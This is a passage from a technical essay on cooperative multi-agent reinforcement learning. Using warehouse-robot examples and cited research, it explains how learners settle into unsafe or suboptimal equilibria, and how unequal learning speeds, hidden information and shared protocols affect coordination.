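Random exploration can also get the robots out of the unsafe equilibrium. If each robot in the original pallet game picks its action at random slightly more than a fifth of the time, its chance of acting never drops below 10%, and both robots learn to act. But while the randomness lasts, each robot acts only about 90% of the time, so the pallet still falls about 19% of the time. The operator has to reduce the randomness once both robots have learned to act.

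Another approach is to train the agents together, often with a central critic, a component that sees every agent's actions during training and estimates how good they are. This critic can learn that row 1 with column 1 gives a reward of 11. Yet *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that, in the climbing game, agents with a central critic have the same expected gradient as agents with separate critics. Each agent still controls only its own action, so its update averages the critic's estimates over whatever the partner currently does. Against a random partner, row 1 again averages −6.3.

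One could instead learn a value for every joint action and have a single program pick the best, but ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests this approach on a climbing game for larger teams, and the network for joint actions fails to learn their values in the training time allowed.

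A common compromise is to split the team's value into parts that each agent can maximise separately. QMIX is a widely used method of this kind. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) reports that QMIX missed the best joint action in a similar game with three actions per agent, and that WQMIX and ResQ, two methods designed to overcome QMIX's limits, still misestimated the values.

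Some algorithms come with a proof that they reach the team optimum. *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests one on a game that gives a reward of 15 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does, and 10 otherwise. The algorithm found the 15, while four existing methods settled on the 10s. It replaces each joint action's value with the exponential of α times its lead over the current joint action. Suppose the agents currently receive 10 and α is 1. The 15 then becomes e⁵, or about 148, while the −12 becomes almost zero. With a partner who chooses among the three actions at random, A averages about 49 and each alternative about 0.7, so the penalty no longer makes A look worse than the alternatives.

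The proof assumes that each state has a unique best joint action, that every agent sees the full state, and that the values of joint actions stay fixed while the policies improve. It also keeps an agent's partners at their initial policies while that agent improves, whereas the working algorithm uses their current ones. α must exceed ln(1/p) divided by the gap between the best and second-best values, where p is the probability that the partners play their part of the best joint action. With a gap of 5, α has to be above 0.22 if p is one third, and above 1.38 if p is one in a thousand. An operator doesn't know the gap in advance, and Chen and colleagues cap the exponential to prevent very large updates.

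An agent can also account for how its partner learns. In the pallet game, A's flagging raises B's slope, so a little unprofitable flagging now can teach B to check. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, add a correction of this kind to the ordinary gradient. They show that it makes agents more likely to enter the region from which they converge to the desired equilibrium, provided the correction points the right way locally. The correction must then fade out, because a permanent one could move the points where the agents settle. Their experiments cover small games and preliminary tests with neural networks.

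Changing the game may be simpler than changing the learning rule. If B could see A's flag before deciding whether to check, it would learn to check after each flag, and flagging would then raise the reward. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach, letting agents' choices depend on one another's actions. Updating the policies in turn, as Kuba and colleagues do, would not help, because neither robot gains by being the first to leave "neither acts". However, a robot that depends on its partner's action needs a reliable way to observe it, and in the pallet game B could find out whether there was a flag only by taking a penalty of 5.

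### How bad an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost the agents could achieve together. In the pallet game it is 50/10 = 5, and it grows without limit as the penalty for a fall rises.

Some special classes of team game limit how far an equilibrium can fall below the optimum. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) covers games in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state. For one family of shared rewards, modelled on covering problems, it proves that every equilibrium achieves more than half of the optimal reward. In a covering problem, the agents' efforts substitute for one another, so a second robot watching the same aisle adds little. This bound doesn't apply to the pallet game, because flagging and checking are worthless without each other.

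The price of anarchy can be misleading. If the operator adds a flat bonus of 9 to every outcome in the pallet game, the costs become 1 and 41 and the price of anarchy jumps from 5 to 41, even though every slope is unchanged and the robots learn exactly as before. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that such shifts can make the ratio unbounded in small congestion games. They also find that the worst equilibria behind some classical bounds are unstable, so learners almost never end up there. This doesn't protect the robots, because "neither acts" is a strict equilibrium, and strict equilibria attract learners that start near them.

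*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) weights each equilibrium by the share of random starts that lead to it under a learning rule that shifts probability towards actions with better-than-average payoffs. In one family of coordination games, the worst case grows in proportion to a parameter w, while the average cost stays between 1.15 and 1.21 times the optimum. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, about 74% of starts lead to the equilibrium whose action does best against a random partner.

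For the pallet game under ordinary gradient steps, the average cost is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 10.8, or 1.08 times the optimum. All of the excess cost comes from the 2% of robot pairs that let every pallet fall, while the other 98% reach the optimum. Those 2% would break a per-pair limit on accidents, however low the average cost is.

### How often current methods miscoordinate

Warehouse robots usually learn with neural networks, so the theorems don't cover them. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several popular methods have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when agents use such networks and update concurrently. A simpler algorithm does have a guarantee, but the paper cautions that small estimation errors can change which equilibrium the agents pick. It also concludes that reaching an equilibrium does not ensure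 that the agents meet separately stated limits on probabilities, so someone has to check those limits directly. *QSIM* (2026) uses a reordered version of the climbing game as a test case and reports that many algorithms miss the payoff of 11 or get stuck at safer choices.

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) measures conflicts between agents that share a reward. In its simulated environment, agents choose tasks spread over a grid. When several pick the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others lose their turn. The study trained nine methods in nine configurations and compared the results in pairs. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121, one method had at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and an operator looking only at reward would have missed this difference.

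Cardei and colleagues then retrained three of the methods with a penalty for agents that lost a conflict. Conflict rates fell by 22%, 12% and 4%, to 0.076, 0.124 and 0.233. Task return changed by less than 0.4% for every method. These conflicts waste time but injure nobody, and they may come from learners that never reached an equilibrium. Still, penalizing the unwanted event reduced it without eliminating it, as in the pallet game.

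A low rate of conflicts doesn't prove good coordination. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, other robots or obstacles blocked only 0.16% of movements under one method, compared with 2.3% under another. But the first method made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the second made 2.7.

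## When agents learn or act at different speeds

The 2% chance that a pair learns to ignore leaning pallets is based on the assumption that both robots learn at the same rate. The upgrade may make one robot learn faster than its partner, in which case the same starting habits can lead the pair to a different equilibrium. If the upgraded robot also moves faster, its partner may have no chance to step in before something goes wrong.

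### Learning speed and the choice of equilibrium

Multiplying an agent's learning rate by 100 makes its steps 100 times longer but leaves their direction alone. An agent with nothing to gain still stays put, so the equilibria don't move. In a team game the agents also still converge. If agent i has learning rate ηᵢ and slope gᵢ, a small joint update raises V by about

η₁g₁² + η₂g₂² + …

which is never negative, whatever the rates. The steps must still be short enough that the slopes barely change within one update, and the fastest agent is now the one most likely to break that condition.

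What changes is the path. At the gates, suppose A always goes north and B always goes south. When both had a learning rate of 0.01, they ended up at the north gate with a reward of 10. Now give A a rate of 0.2. A's slope is −6, so it switches to south in a single update, while B's probability of going north rises only from 0 to 0.1. From then on south is better for both, and they settle for 6. If B has the rate of 0.2 instead, B switches to north at once and they settle on 10. Either way, they meet at the gate that the slow robot was already using. (The difference in speed also cures a fault. When both robots had a rate of 0.2, they swapped gates forever.)

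In the pallet game, A flags with probability x, B checks with probability y, and each learns to act more often only if the other acts more than 10% of the time. Let A learn r times as fast as B, both in small steps. The distances from the 10% mark, x − 0.1 and y − 0.1, then change at rates proportional to r(y − 0.1) and x − 0.1. Multiplying the second rate by √r and adding the first shows that the sum

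(x − 0.1) + √r(y − 0.1)

grows in whichever direction it starts and never changes sign. The pair ends up ignoring pallets if the sum is below zero.

| A's learning speed, relative to B's | Unsafe share of random starts | Start at x = 0.5, y = 0.05 | Start at x = 0.01, y = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | safe | unsafe |
| 10 | 2.7% | safe | safe |
| 100 | 6% | unsafe | safe |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | unsafe | safe |

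In the first start, A flags half the time and B checks 5% of the time. At equal learning speeds, A's flagging has slipped only to 49.7% when B's checking reaches 10%, and the pair learns to flag and check every time. When A learns 100 times as fast, B's rare checking teaches A to stop flagging before B learns to check. A's flagging has fallen to 10% when B's checking has reached only 7%, and both then fall to zero. In the second start, A hardly ever flags and B checks 15% of the time. At equal speeds, B gives up checking before A learns to flag. When A learns faster, its flagging reaches 10% while B still checks 14.9% of the time, so the pair learns to flag and check.

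The fast robot, A, adapts to the current habits of the slow robot, B, so B's habits decide the outcome. As r grows, A's starting point matters less, and in the limit the pair is unsafe exactly when B starts below 10%, which happens in 10% of random starts. Going from r = 1 to r = 100 changes 0.45% of all starts from unsafe to safe and 4.45% from safe to unsafe. At equal speeds, one robot's good habit can make up for the other's bad one, but a very fast learner loses its good habit too soon to do this.

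Raising the penalty for a fall also helps less when the speeds differ. With a penalty of 500, the unsafe share is 0.02% at equal speeds, rises to 0.06% at r = 100, and approaches 1% as r grows.

If B were the upgraded robot, the shares would be the same but would cover different starting points. The pair at x = 0.5, y = 0.05 would then be safe, because A's habit of flagging half the time would determine the outcome. So we can't say in general whether a faster learner makes a team safer. An operator would do better to look at the slower partner. With A upgraded and r = 100, the pair is safe if B starts out checking more than 11% of the time, whatever A does at first.

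### Leaders and followers

Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, show the same effect in a game with separate payoffs. Two players each pick a point on a circle, and each prefers to be near a favourite spot and far from the other player. The game has two stable equilibria. With equal learning rates, two starting points highlighted in the paper lead to the same equilibrium. When one player learns ten times as fast as the other, those starting points can lead elsewhere.

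This game has a potential function, so a team that shared the potential as its cost would have the same slopes and follow the same paths. The potential is −2.19 at the first equilibrium and −1.45 at the second, and lower is better. A team could therefore reach the worse equilibrium just because one member learned faster.

In these simulations the fast player soon minimizes its own cost given the slow player's current choice, then waits for the slow player to move. Chasnov and colleagues compare the slow player to a leader and the fast one to a follower, and conclude that the slow player has the advantage. They also simulate four particles that cross a circle while avoiding one another and using little fuel, and the particles settle on different paths depending on which of them learns slowly. With a shared reward no member can gain at another's expense, so the advantage disappears. But the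 slow member still leads, and may lead the group to a poor outcome.

They warn that in general games, an agent that slows its learning can make a stable equilibrium unstable, so that the players never settle there. This can't happen in a team with a shared reward and small steps, because V keeps rising at any mix of learning rates.

People may adapt differently from a learning program. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), 20 people used a mouse or touchscreen to try to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden action of a machine, which was lowering its own loss by gradient descent at one of seven rates. At the slowest rate, play matched the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, it matched the Stackelberg equilibrium, the point a person would choose when moving first and anticipating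 the machine's response, and people did better than at the slowest rate. If people had been following their own gradients, the machine's speed could not have changed where play settled. The likely explanation is that a fast machine responds to each movement almost at once, so the person sees a bar height that already includes the machine's response.

This experiment suggests that a fast partner can help, but it is only indirect evidence about teams because the costs were neither aligned nor opposed. Suppose A always checks as often as B in the pallet game. The reward is then −50 if B never checks, falls to −50.5 if B checks 10% of the time, and rises to −10 if B always checks. B would find the −10 if it tried the whole range, but if it started below 10% and followed the slope of the reward, it would go back to never checking.

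### When everyone learns fast or slowly

In the pallet game, only the ratio of the two learning rates matters, so doubling both changes nothing as long as the steps stay small. Koh, Li and Uzui (2024), in *Inertial Coordination Games*, study a setting where the common speed matters, because the players are learning about the world while past behaviour also shapes their payoffs. Many players repeatedly choose between a safe action, which pays a fixed c, and a joint action, which pays θ plus the share of players who took it last time. Nobody knows θ, but each player receives private, noisy signals about it.

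The result depends on how fast the precision of the players' estimates (one divided by the variance) grows over time t. If it grows more slowly than t², all players end up choosing the action that would be best if half the others chose it, however play began. If it grows faster than t², early behaviour can decide the outcome.

Learning θ slowly can lower or raise players' payoffs. Suppose the joint action pays θ plus the share of players who take it, and the alternative pays c = 1. If θ = 0.4 and 75% of players start with the joint action, those who learn θ at once compare 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 with 1, stay with it and end up with 1.4. Slow learners abandon it, because it would pay only 0.9 if half the players took part, and get 1. If θ = 0.6 and only 25% start with the joint action, instant learners compare 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 with 1 and give it up, while slow learners end up with 1.6.

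In this model, learning from a stream of independent signals of equal quality counts as slow. If players meet a random partner in every round and pool what they know, their precision doubles each round, which counts as fast. Sharing data could therefore make a fleet's early habits matter more. The players have separate payoffs and all learn at the same speed, so the model complements the pallet game but does not test it.

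### Unequal rates on purpose

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have agents learn at different rates to improve the team's learning. In their opening example, three agents see noisy readings of the same number. Each multiplies its reading by a weight, and all three share a penalty equal to the squared error of the average of their weighted readings. The best weight is 6/7, or about 0.86. If all three begin at 1 and recalculate at the same time, their weights go to 0.67, then 1.11, then 0.52, and the swings grow by a third each round. If they take turns, the weights settle.

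Taking turns wastes time because only one agent learns at a time. So Nekoei and colleagues let one agent learn fast while the others learn slowly, and rotate the fast role. On 12 simulated tasks, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.53 to 0.60 for one standard algorithm and from 0.36 to 0.40 for another. The first algorithm improved on two of the three robot-warehouse tasks and did about as well on the third.

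Some of this gain may come from extra tuning, because the new method has three settings to adjust and the ordinary one has only a learning rate. When both versions of the second algorithm had 50 tuning trials each, the new one still scored higher on 7 of 10 tasks. These scores measure only reward, so they leave out any harm the reward doesn't capture. The rotation also matters because it prevents any one agent from always being the slow leader, whereas the upgraded warehouse robot would always be the fast learner.

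### Which theorems allow unequal rates

Like Leonardos and colleagues, Fox and colleagues state their theorem for one learning rate that all agents share. Their proof that the potential never falls treats each agent's parameters separately, so that part would still hold if agents had different rates, provided each rate stayed below the limit Fox and colleagues set. They do not prove the rest of the theorem for that case.

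Maheshwari and colleagues let agents learn at different rates, as long as the ratio between the rates stays within fixed bounds. For example, on the nth visit to a state, each agent may move its policy by its own constant divided by the same power of n, so A can learn 100 times as fast as B forever. The 2019 analysis by Chasnov and colleagues covers a ratio that keeps growing, for agents that choose unrestricted numbers rather than probabilities between 0 and 1. In a potential game with isolated resting points, these agents still settle at one of those points, provided the fast agent has a single point to settle at for any fixed choice by the slow one.

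These guarantees apply equally to safe and unsafe equilibria. Maheshwari and colleagues' agents follow a different learning rule from the one used for the table. If we ignore their random exploration, the pair that starts at x = 0.5, y = 0.05 still becomes unsafe under this rule once A is about 30 times as fast as B, compared with 64 times under the gradient rule.

### Acting faster than a partner can respond

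Suppose the upgrade also lets A make 100 moves in the time B needs to check the area and respond once. If each robot updates its policy after every action of its own, A also learns about 100 times as fast as B. But a more direct problem arises even if both robots have stopped learning.

The theorems of Leonardos, Fox and Maheshwari and their colleagues all describe agents that act at every step. An operator who applies one of them with a step for each of B's checks is treating A as though it moved once per check. Say each of A's moves has a 1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of harm before B's next check is then 1% for one move, 9.6% for ten and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% for a hundred. (If the danger came from one lasting condition, such as a picker who is either in the aisle or not, the chances would not pile up like this.)

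A better model has one step for each of A's moves. Its state includes a counter of the moves left until B can respond, and B's choices have no effect until the counter reaches zero. Both agents now act at every step and receive the same reward, so this is an ordinary team game and the theorems apply again.

This makes the guaranteed convergence much slower. For a reward one check later to be worth 0.9 of a reward now, the discount factor for each move must be 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.99895. The learning rate that Leonardos and colleagues' theorem allows depends on the cube of one minus that factor, so it becomes about 950,000 times smaller.

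B can't react any sooner in the corrected model. Its best response is now the best rule for acting once in every 100 of A's moves, and equilibrium requires only that no other rule of that kind would do better. Suppose that every accident gives ten moves' warning, perhaps because a load starts to shift. Before the upgrade, A made ten moves per check, so a check always fell within the warning and B could prevent every accident. After the upgrade, a check falls within the warning only 10% of the time, so B could miss nine accidents out of ten even while playing its best response.

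Whether A learns to wait for B depends on the reward. Suppose each move adds 0.2 to the shared reward, the first move after a check is harmless, and every later move has a 1% chance of an accident that reduces the reward by L. A later move is then worth 0.2 − 0.01L on average. If L is 10, this is positive, so A makes all 100 moves and the chance of an accident between checks is 63%. If L is 50, it is negative, so A makes one move and waits. The pair is at its team optimum in both cases, but A avoids the risk of an accident only when L is above 20, and then the operator gains nothing from A's extra speed.

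The operator could instead limit how many moves A makes between checks. If each move has a 1% risk of harm, a limit of five moves keeps the chance of harm before the next check just under 5%. A safeguard that runs at A's speed, like the barrier function in *JaxRobotarium*, would remove the dependence on B's reaction time, but only for the harms its designers built it to prevent. For example, a barrier function that keeps robots apart would not prevent harm from a leaning pallet.

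## When team members see different things

Slowing A down gives B time to respond, but B also has to know there is something to respond to. Suppose A stands at a corner and can see whether the crossing ahead is clear (90% of the time) or dangerous (10%). B is round the corner and cannot see the crossing. A shows a green or red lamp, and B then goes or waits. Both robots earn 1 if B goes when the crossing is clear or waits when it is dangerous, and 0 otherwise.

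If A shows red only in danger and B waits only on red, the pair earns 1 every time. But suppose A always shows green and B always goes, whatever the lamp shows. They earn 0.9 on average, and B drives into every danger. If A alone starts to use the red lamp, B goes anyway and the reward stays at 0.9. If B alone starts to watch the lamp, it sees only green, and waiting on green would earn 0.1. Neither robot can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. (B could equally be a person deciding whether to defer to A.)

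The bad equilibrium exists only because the robots see different things. If B could see the crossing for itself, its best response would always be the right choice, because the reward depends only on what B does.

It is less rigid than the unsafe equilibrium in the pallet game, because neither robot loses anything by changing alone. B could learn from an occasional red, provided the signal was good enough. If A shows red with probability a in danger and probability b when the crossing is clear, B learns to wait on red only if 0.1a is greater than 0.9b, so red has to be more than nine times as likely in danger. When a and b start at random and B learns much faster than A, B ends up ignoring the lamp in 8 pairs out of 9. The remaining ninth includes pairs that use the reverse code, in which green means danger. Once B ignores the lamp, what A shows no longer affects the reward, so A has nothing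 to learn from.

A higher penalty makes the pair fail differently. Suppose driving into danger gives −10 instead of 0. Without a usable signal, going is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and waiting is worth 0.1, so B never goes. The pair is now safe but delivers nothing, and again neither robot can improve the result alone.

### Optimal for each agent, optimal for the team

Economists and control theorists studied such problems long before anyone trained robots on them. Roy Radner's 1959 paper *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* defines a team decision problem as one with two or more decisions, which can depend on different information about the environment, and a random payoff. Team theorists call a Nash equilibrium of such a problem "person-by-person optimal" and call only the best joint strategy "team-optimal".

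*Regularized Stochastic Team Problems* (2020) notes that a team can have infinitely many equilibria. The crossing example does, because if B always goes, any lamp policy too unreliable to change B's behaviour gives an equilibrium. Eight ninths of A's possible lamp policies are this unreliable.

Radner found that the two kinds of optimality coincide when the team is static and the cost is a smooth, convex function of the members' actions. In a static team, no member's action affects what another member sees. Convexity means that the average of two joint actions never costs more than the average of their costs.

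Two robots, A and B, pushing a trolley meet these conditions. Let x be the difference between the push the trolley needs and the standard push. Each robot measures x with some error, and x and the errors are normally distributed with the same variance. Each robot then multiplies its reading by a weight and adds the result to its standard push. The team tries to minimize the squared error of the total push plus the square of each robot's extra push. A's best weight is (1 − B's weight)/4, and B's follows the same formula. The only equilibrium is therefore a weight of 0.2 for both, so the pair can't get stuck in a worse one. If B starts at 0, A chooses 0.25, B then chooses 0.1875, A chooses 0.203, and both weights approach 0.2.

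The trolley robots use linear rules, which multiply an observation by a fixed number. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits Radner with showing that linear rules are optimal when every random quantity follows a bell curve and the cost is quadratic. Radner's general theorem also assumes local finiteness, a technical condition. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that this condition fails in some applications and presents weaker ones that Krainak and colleagues found after Radner's work.

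The crossing breaks both of the main conditions, because A's lamp determines what B sees and mixing two good joint policies can give a bad one. If both robots use red for danger, the reward is 1, and it is also 1 if both use the reverse code. Halfway between the two codes, A shows each colour half the time regardless of the danger and B goes half the time regardless of the colour, so the average reward is only 0.5.

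### Actions that carry information

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that bell curves and a quadratic penalty are not enough once one agent's action affects what another sees. His problem has two controllers, which we can picture as robots, A and B, moving a crate to a mark on a rail. The crate's starting position follows a bell curve centred on the mark, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. A sees exactly where the crate is, but moving it u metres adds a penalty of 0.04u². B then moves it without penalty, but measures its new position with an error whose standard deviation is 1 metre. Both robots receive the same total penalty, which is A's penalty for moving the crate plus the square of the crate's final distance from the mark.

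Under the best linear rules, A leaves the crate at about 96% of its original distance from the mark, and B moves it back by about 96% of the distance it reads. The average cost is 0.96, nearly all of it from B's reading errors. In Witsenhausen's alternative, A moves the crate to one of two fixed points, say 4 metres to the left or right of the mark, choosing the side the crate is already on. B's reading is then close to −4 or 4, so B almost always knows exactly where the crate is and can move it to the mark. The average cost falls to about 0.365, and B's errors account for only 0.002 of that.

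A crate starts 1 metre from the mark, and A moves it further away to send B a message through the crate's position. Someone who watched only A would think the move was a mistake.

The best pair of linear rules is also an equilibrium, because each robot's best response to a linear rule is linear. Once two robots have learned these rules, neither can improve by changing only its own, even though another joint policy would cut the cost by 62%.

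A single controller that saw everything would do best with a linear rule. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) explains that splitting the information between two controllers makes the problem non-convex, so the optimum is hard to find. Numerical searches have found near-optimal rules shaped like sloped steps. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, establish exactly when linear rules are best. For each spread of starting positions, there is a threshold for the penalty on moving, below which every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear. Where linear rules are optimal, they give the solution as a formula. In the nonlinear region, they prove that no optimal rule for the first controller belongs to a broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes everything built from finitely many polynomials and exponentials.

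### Hidden states and the convergence theorems

The general model for a team like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Each agent chooses its actions based on its own observations so far. The joint action and the state determine the shared reward and the probabilities of the next state.

An agent may need its whole history of observations, because an old observation can still be informative about the present. The number of possible policies is very large as a result. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent has 16,384 deterministic policies for a three-step task, so a pair of agents has about 268 million joint policies. For five steps, each agent has about 4.6 billion billion policies.

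Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that when two or more agents see different things and act for a limited number of steps, finding the team optimum is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. A single agent that sees the whole state can find its optimum in polynomial time. Even when each team member decides only once, finding the optimum is NP-hard in general, a result that *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* attributes to Tsitsiklis and Athans.

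Independent learners aim only for an equilibrium, and they keep part of their guarantee even when they see different things. They still share one value V, so small gradient steps still raise it, and if the task has a limited number of steps, agents that take turns improving must still eventually stop improving.

The last step of the proof by Leonardos and colleagues no longer holds when agents can't see the state, because an agent that gains nothing from small changes to its policy may not be playing a best response. Suppose one robot passes two junctions that look alike, and doesn't remember the first when it reaches the second. It earns 10 for turning north at both, 6 for turning south at both, and 0 otherwise. If it turns north with probability p, its expected reward is 10p² + 6(1 − p)². At p = 0 a small increase in p lowers the reward, so the robot keeps turning south and earns 6, although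 always turning north would earn 10. It gets stuck in the same way as the two robots at the south gate, but on its own. A team of such robots can therefore settle on a joint policy that is not even a Nash equilibrium.

Memory can fix this. If the robot remembers its first turn, it can tell the two junctions apart, and we can treat its whole history as the state. But the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the task, and the robot has to keep encountering all of them to learn what to do in each.

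Maheshwari and colleagues' learning rule needs a separate value for each action in each state, and they leave hidden states to future work. At the crossing, B has only one value for going, which covers both "clear" and "dangerous", so if A's lamp never changes, B learns that going is worth 0.9.

### A protocol agreed beforehand

Stronger guarantees are possible if the agents agree on a protocol before they start. Two papers study players who cannot communicate while they learn. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (Feng, Parada and colleagues, 2026) considers bandits, which are problems without states where each joint action has an unknown average reward, and allows rare extreme rewards. *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (Xu, Bi and Chang, 2026) adds states, which every player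 sees, and uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state.

Both papers measure regret, the total reward the team loses compared with always playing the best joint policy. They consider three settings. In the first, all players receive the same reward but don't see each other's actions. In the second, they see each other's actions, but each receives its own random draw from the same reward distribution, so their rewards are equal only on average. In the third, they have private draws and don't see each other's actions.

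| What players see | How they stay in step | Regret after T steps, Feng and colleagues | Regret after T steps, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reward, hidden actions | Identical calculations | Grows as log T | Grows as √T |
| Private rewards, visible actions | Deliberate deviations | Grows as log T | Grows as √T |
| Private rewards, hidden actions | A fixed timetable | Grows as log² T | Grows as T^(2/3) |

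In the first setting, every player keeps an estimate for every joint action and runs the same deterministic algorithm with the same tie-breaking rule. Because they all receive the same rewards, their estimates stay identical, and each player can work out the others' actions without seeing them.

When rewards are private, the players' estimates of each joint action's reward diverge. If the players can see each other's actions, they go through the joint actions in an agreed order. A player who becomes confident that the next joint action is worse than another deliberately takes a different action. The others see this and drop that joint action from the list. In the third setting, the players can't see each other's actions either, so they follow a timetable for trying joint actions that depends only on the clock, and each then picks the joint action with the best estimate.

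These guarantees concern the best joint action, so they are stronger than convergence to some equilibrium. In the pallet game, two robots using the first protocol would try all four joint actions and learn that they should both act. The pallet falls unless they both do, so they would drop it at least three times. The protocol could also solve the crossing, where A has four possible rules for its lamp and B has four for responding to it. That makes 16 joint actions to compare, two of which earn 1. This approach soon becomes impractical for longer tasks, because regret in both papers grows with the number of joint actions, and the example with three steps already has 268 million.

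Feng and colleagues tested their algorithms on two players with two actions each, over a million rounds. The four joint actions had average rewards of 0.44, 0.57, 0.91 and 0.25. Average regret over ten runs was 214 with a common reward and hidden actions, 292 with private rewards and hidden actions, and 4,115 with private rewards and visible actions. Regret was highest in the last setting because the players there needed about eight times as many samples to rule out a joint action. After about 70,000 rounds they had ruled out every inferior joint action, and their regret stopped growing.

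Xu and colleagues report no experiments, and their practical estimate looks too optimistic. For two players with three actions each, ten states and episodes of 20 steps, they put the loss per episode below 0.1 after about 100,000 episodes. But even without its constants and logarithms, the formula in their theorem gives a loss of about 54 per episode at that point, more than the maximum possible reward of 20. The loss falls below 0.1 only after about 29 billion episodes. The formula is an upper limit, so real players might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

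The third setting has a further gap. If meeting at either gate is worth exactly 10, each robot's private rewards will make one gate look slightly better, and half the time the robots will favour different gates. The rule for breaking ties doesn't help, because neither robot sees an exact tie. The proof by Feng and colleagues assumes a single best joint action, so it doesn't cover this case. Xu and colleagues only sketch their proof for this setting, and the sketch assumes that close estimates lead all players to the same choice.

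### When one agent adopts a better algorithm

Feng and colleagues' theorems hold "if all players follow" the algorithm, and Xu and colleagues' theorems depend on the same condition. Neither paper analyses a team in which one player switches to another algorithm, as the upgraded warehouse robot might.

Suppose both robots in the climbing game start with the first protocol, and the upgrade then gives A an algorithm that keeps a value for each of its own three actions instead of all nine joint actions, so it learns faster. While B tries its columns equally often, row 3 has the best average, so A settles on it. B still assumes A is playing the scheduled row, so it records the rewards from row 3 under all three rows. Column 3 then looks best to B, and the pair earns 5. The robots can climb from there to 7, as independent learners do, but two robots on the old protocol would have found the 11.

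Upgrading one robot would also gain little here. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, players with a common reward lost a total of 214 over a million rounds, so no better algorithm could have gained them more than that on average. If a mismatch had kept them on the second-best joint action throughout, they would have lost 0.34 per round, or 340,000 in total.

When agents can see each other's actions, the effect of upgrading A depends on what the upgrade changes. If A only gets more accurate estimates, the team benefits, because one player's signal is enough to remove a bad joint action. But under the protocol, any deviation counts as such a signal. If A sees a picker in its path and steps aside instead of taking its scheduled action, B permanently drops the scheduled joint action, even if it was the best one.

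The same problem can arise after learning has finished. In the crate example, suppose the operator replaces B with a robot that learned alongside a linear partner. The new B moves the crate by 96% of its reading, while A still places crates 4 metres from the mark. The average cost rises from 0.365 to about 1.31, which is worse than the 0.96 for two linear robots. An operator who relies on a protocol therefore has to upgrade both robots together or ensure that the upgraded one still follows the protocol.

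### Help that nobody sees

An agent may also fail to learn a useful action because its partner never sees it. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study this with two agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and both agents earn a further 1 if both doors open within 150 steps. To earn the shared reward, the first agent must drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

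Each agent also has its own reward, so this is not a pure team game. But the first agent loses nothing by dropping the key after opening the door. As with the lamp at the crossing, this helps only if the other agent has learned to make use of it, in this case by picking up the key and using it.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms, each with ten random seeds and 32 parallel environments for 10,000 episodes. By the end of training, the agents opened both doors less often under all nine algorithms than agents that acted at random, which succeeded in only a few percent of episodes. Under four of the algorithms, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. Under two others, they learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help with any of the four algorithms that the researchers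 retested.

Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent a record of its own last action. Agents trained with a simple policy gradient method now succeeded far more often than random ones, while the three more complex methods still failed. This may be because the record lets an agent connect the later reward to having dropped the key. The simple method's results still varied a lot between runs, so Malenfant and Richards made them steadier by adding a correction to the gradient that accounts for learning. An agent can compute this correction from its own policy alone, but it must know which part of its reward is shared.

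The agents never opened both doors when they received only the individual rewards. With only the collective reward, which makes the task a true team game, they sometimes succeeded, but much less often than with both rewards. An extra reward for dropping the key after opening the door sped up learning, but a penalty for holding on to the key seemed to make the agents avoid the key altogether.

The order of moves mattered too. In most runs, the same agent moved first in every episode. When the researchers chose the first mover at random, the agents almost never opened both doors. The task is small and the agents have limited memory, so larger systems might do better, especially if they can communicate. Malenfant and Richards leave open why several standard methods failed even with the record of past actions.

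## When an AI knows more than the person it assists

In the crossing example, robot A could see the danger and robot B could not. If B is instead a person and A is an AI system that works for her, the AI may still see more of the world than she does, but she knows what she wants and the AI may not.

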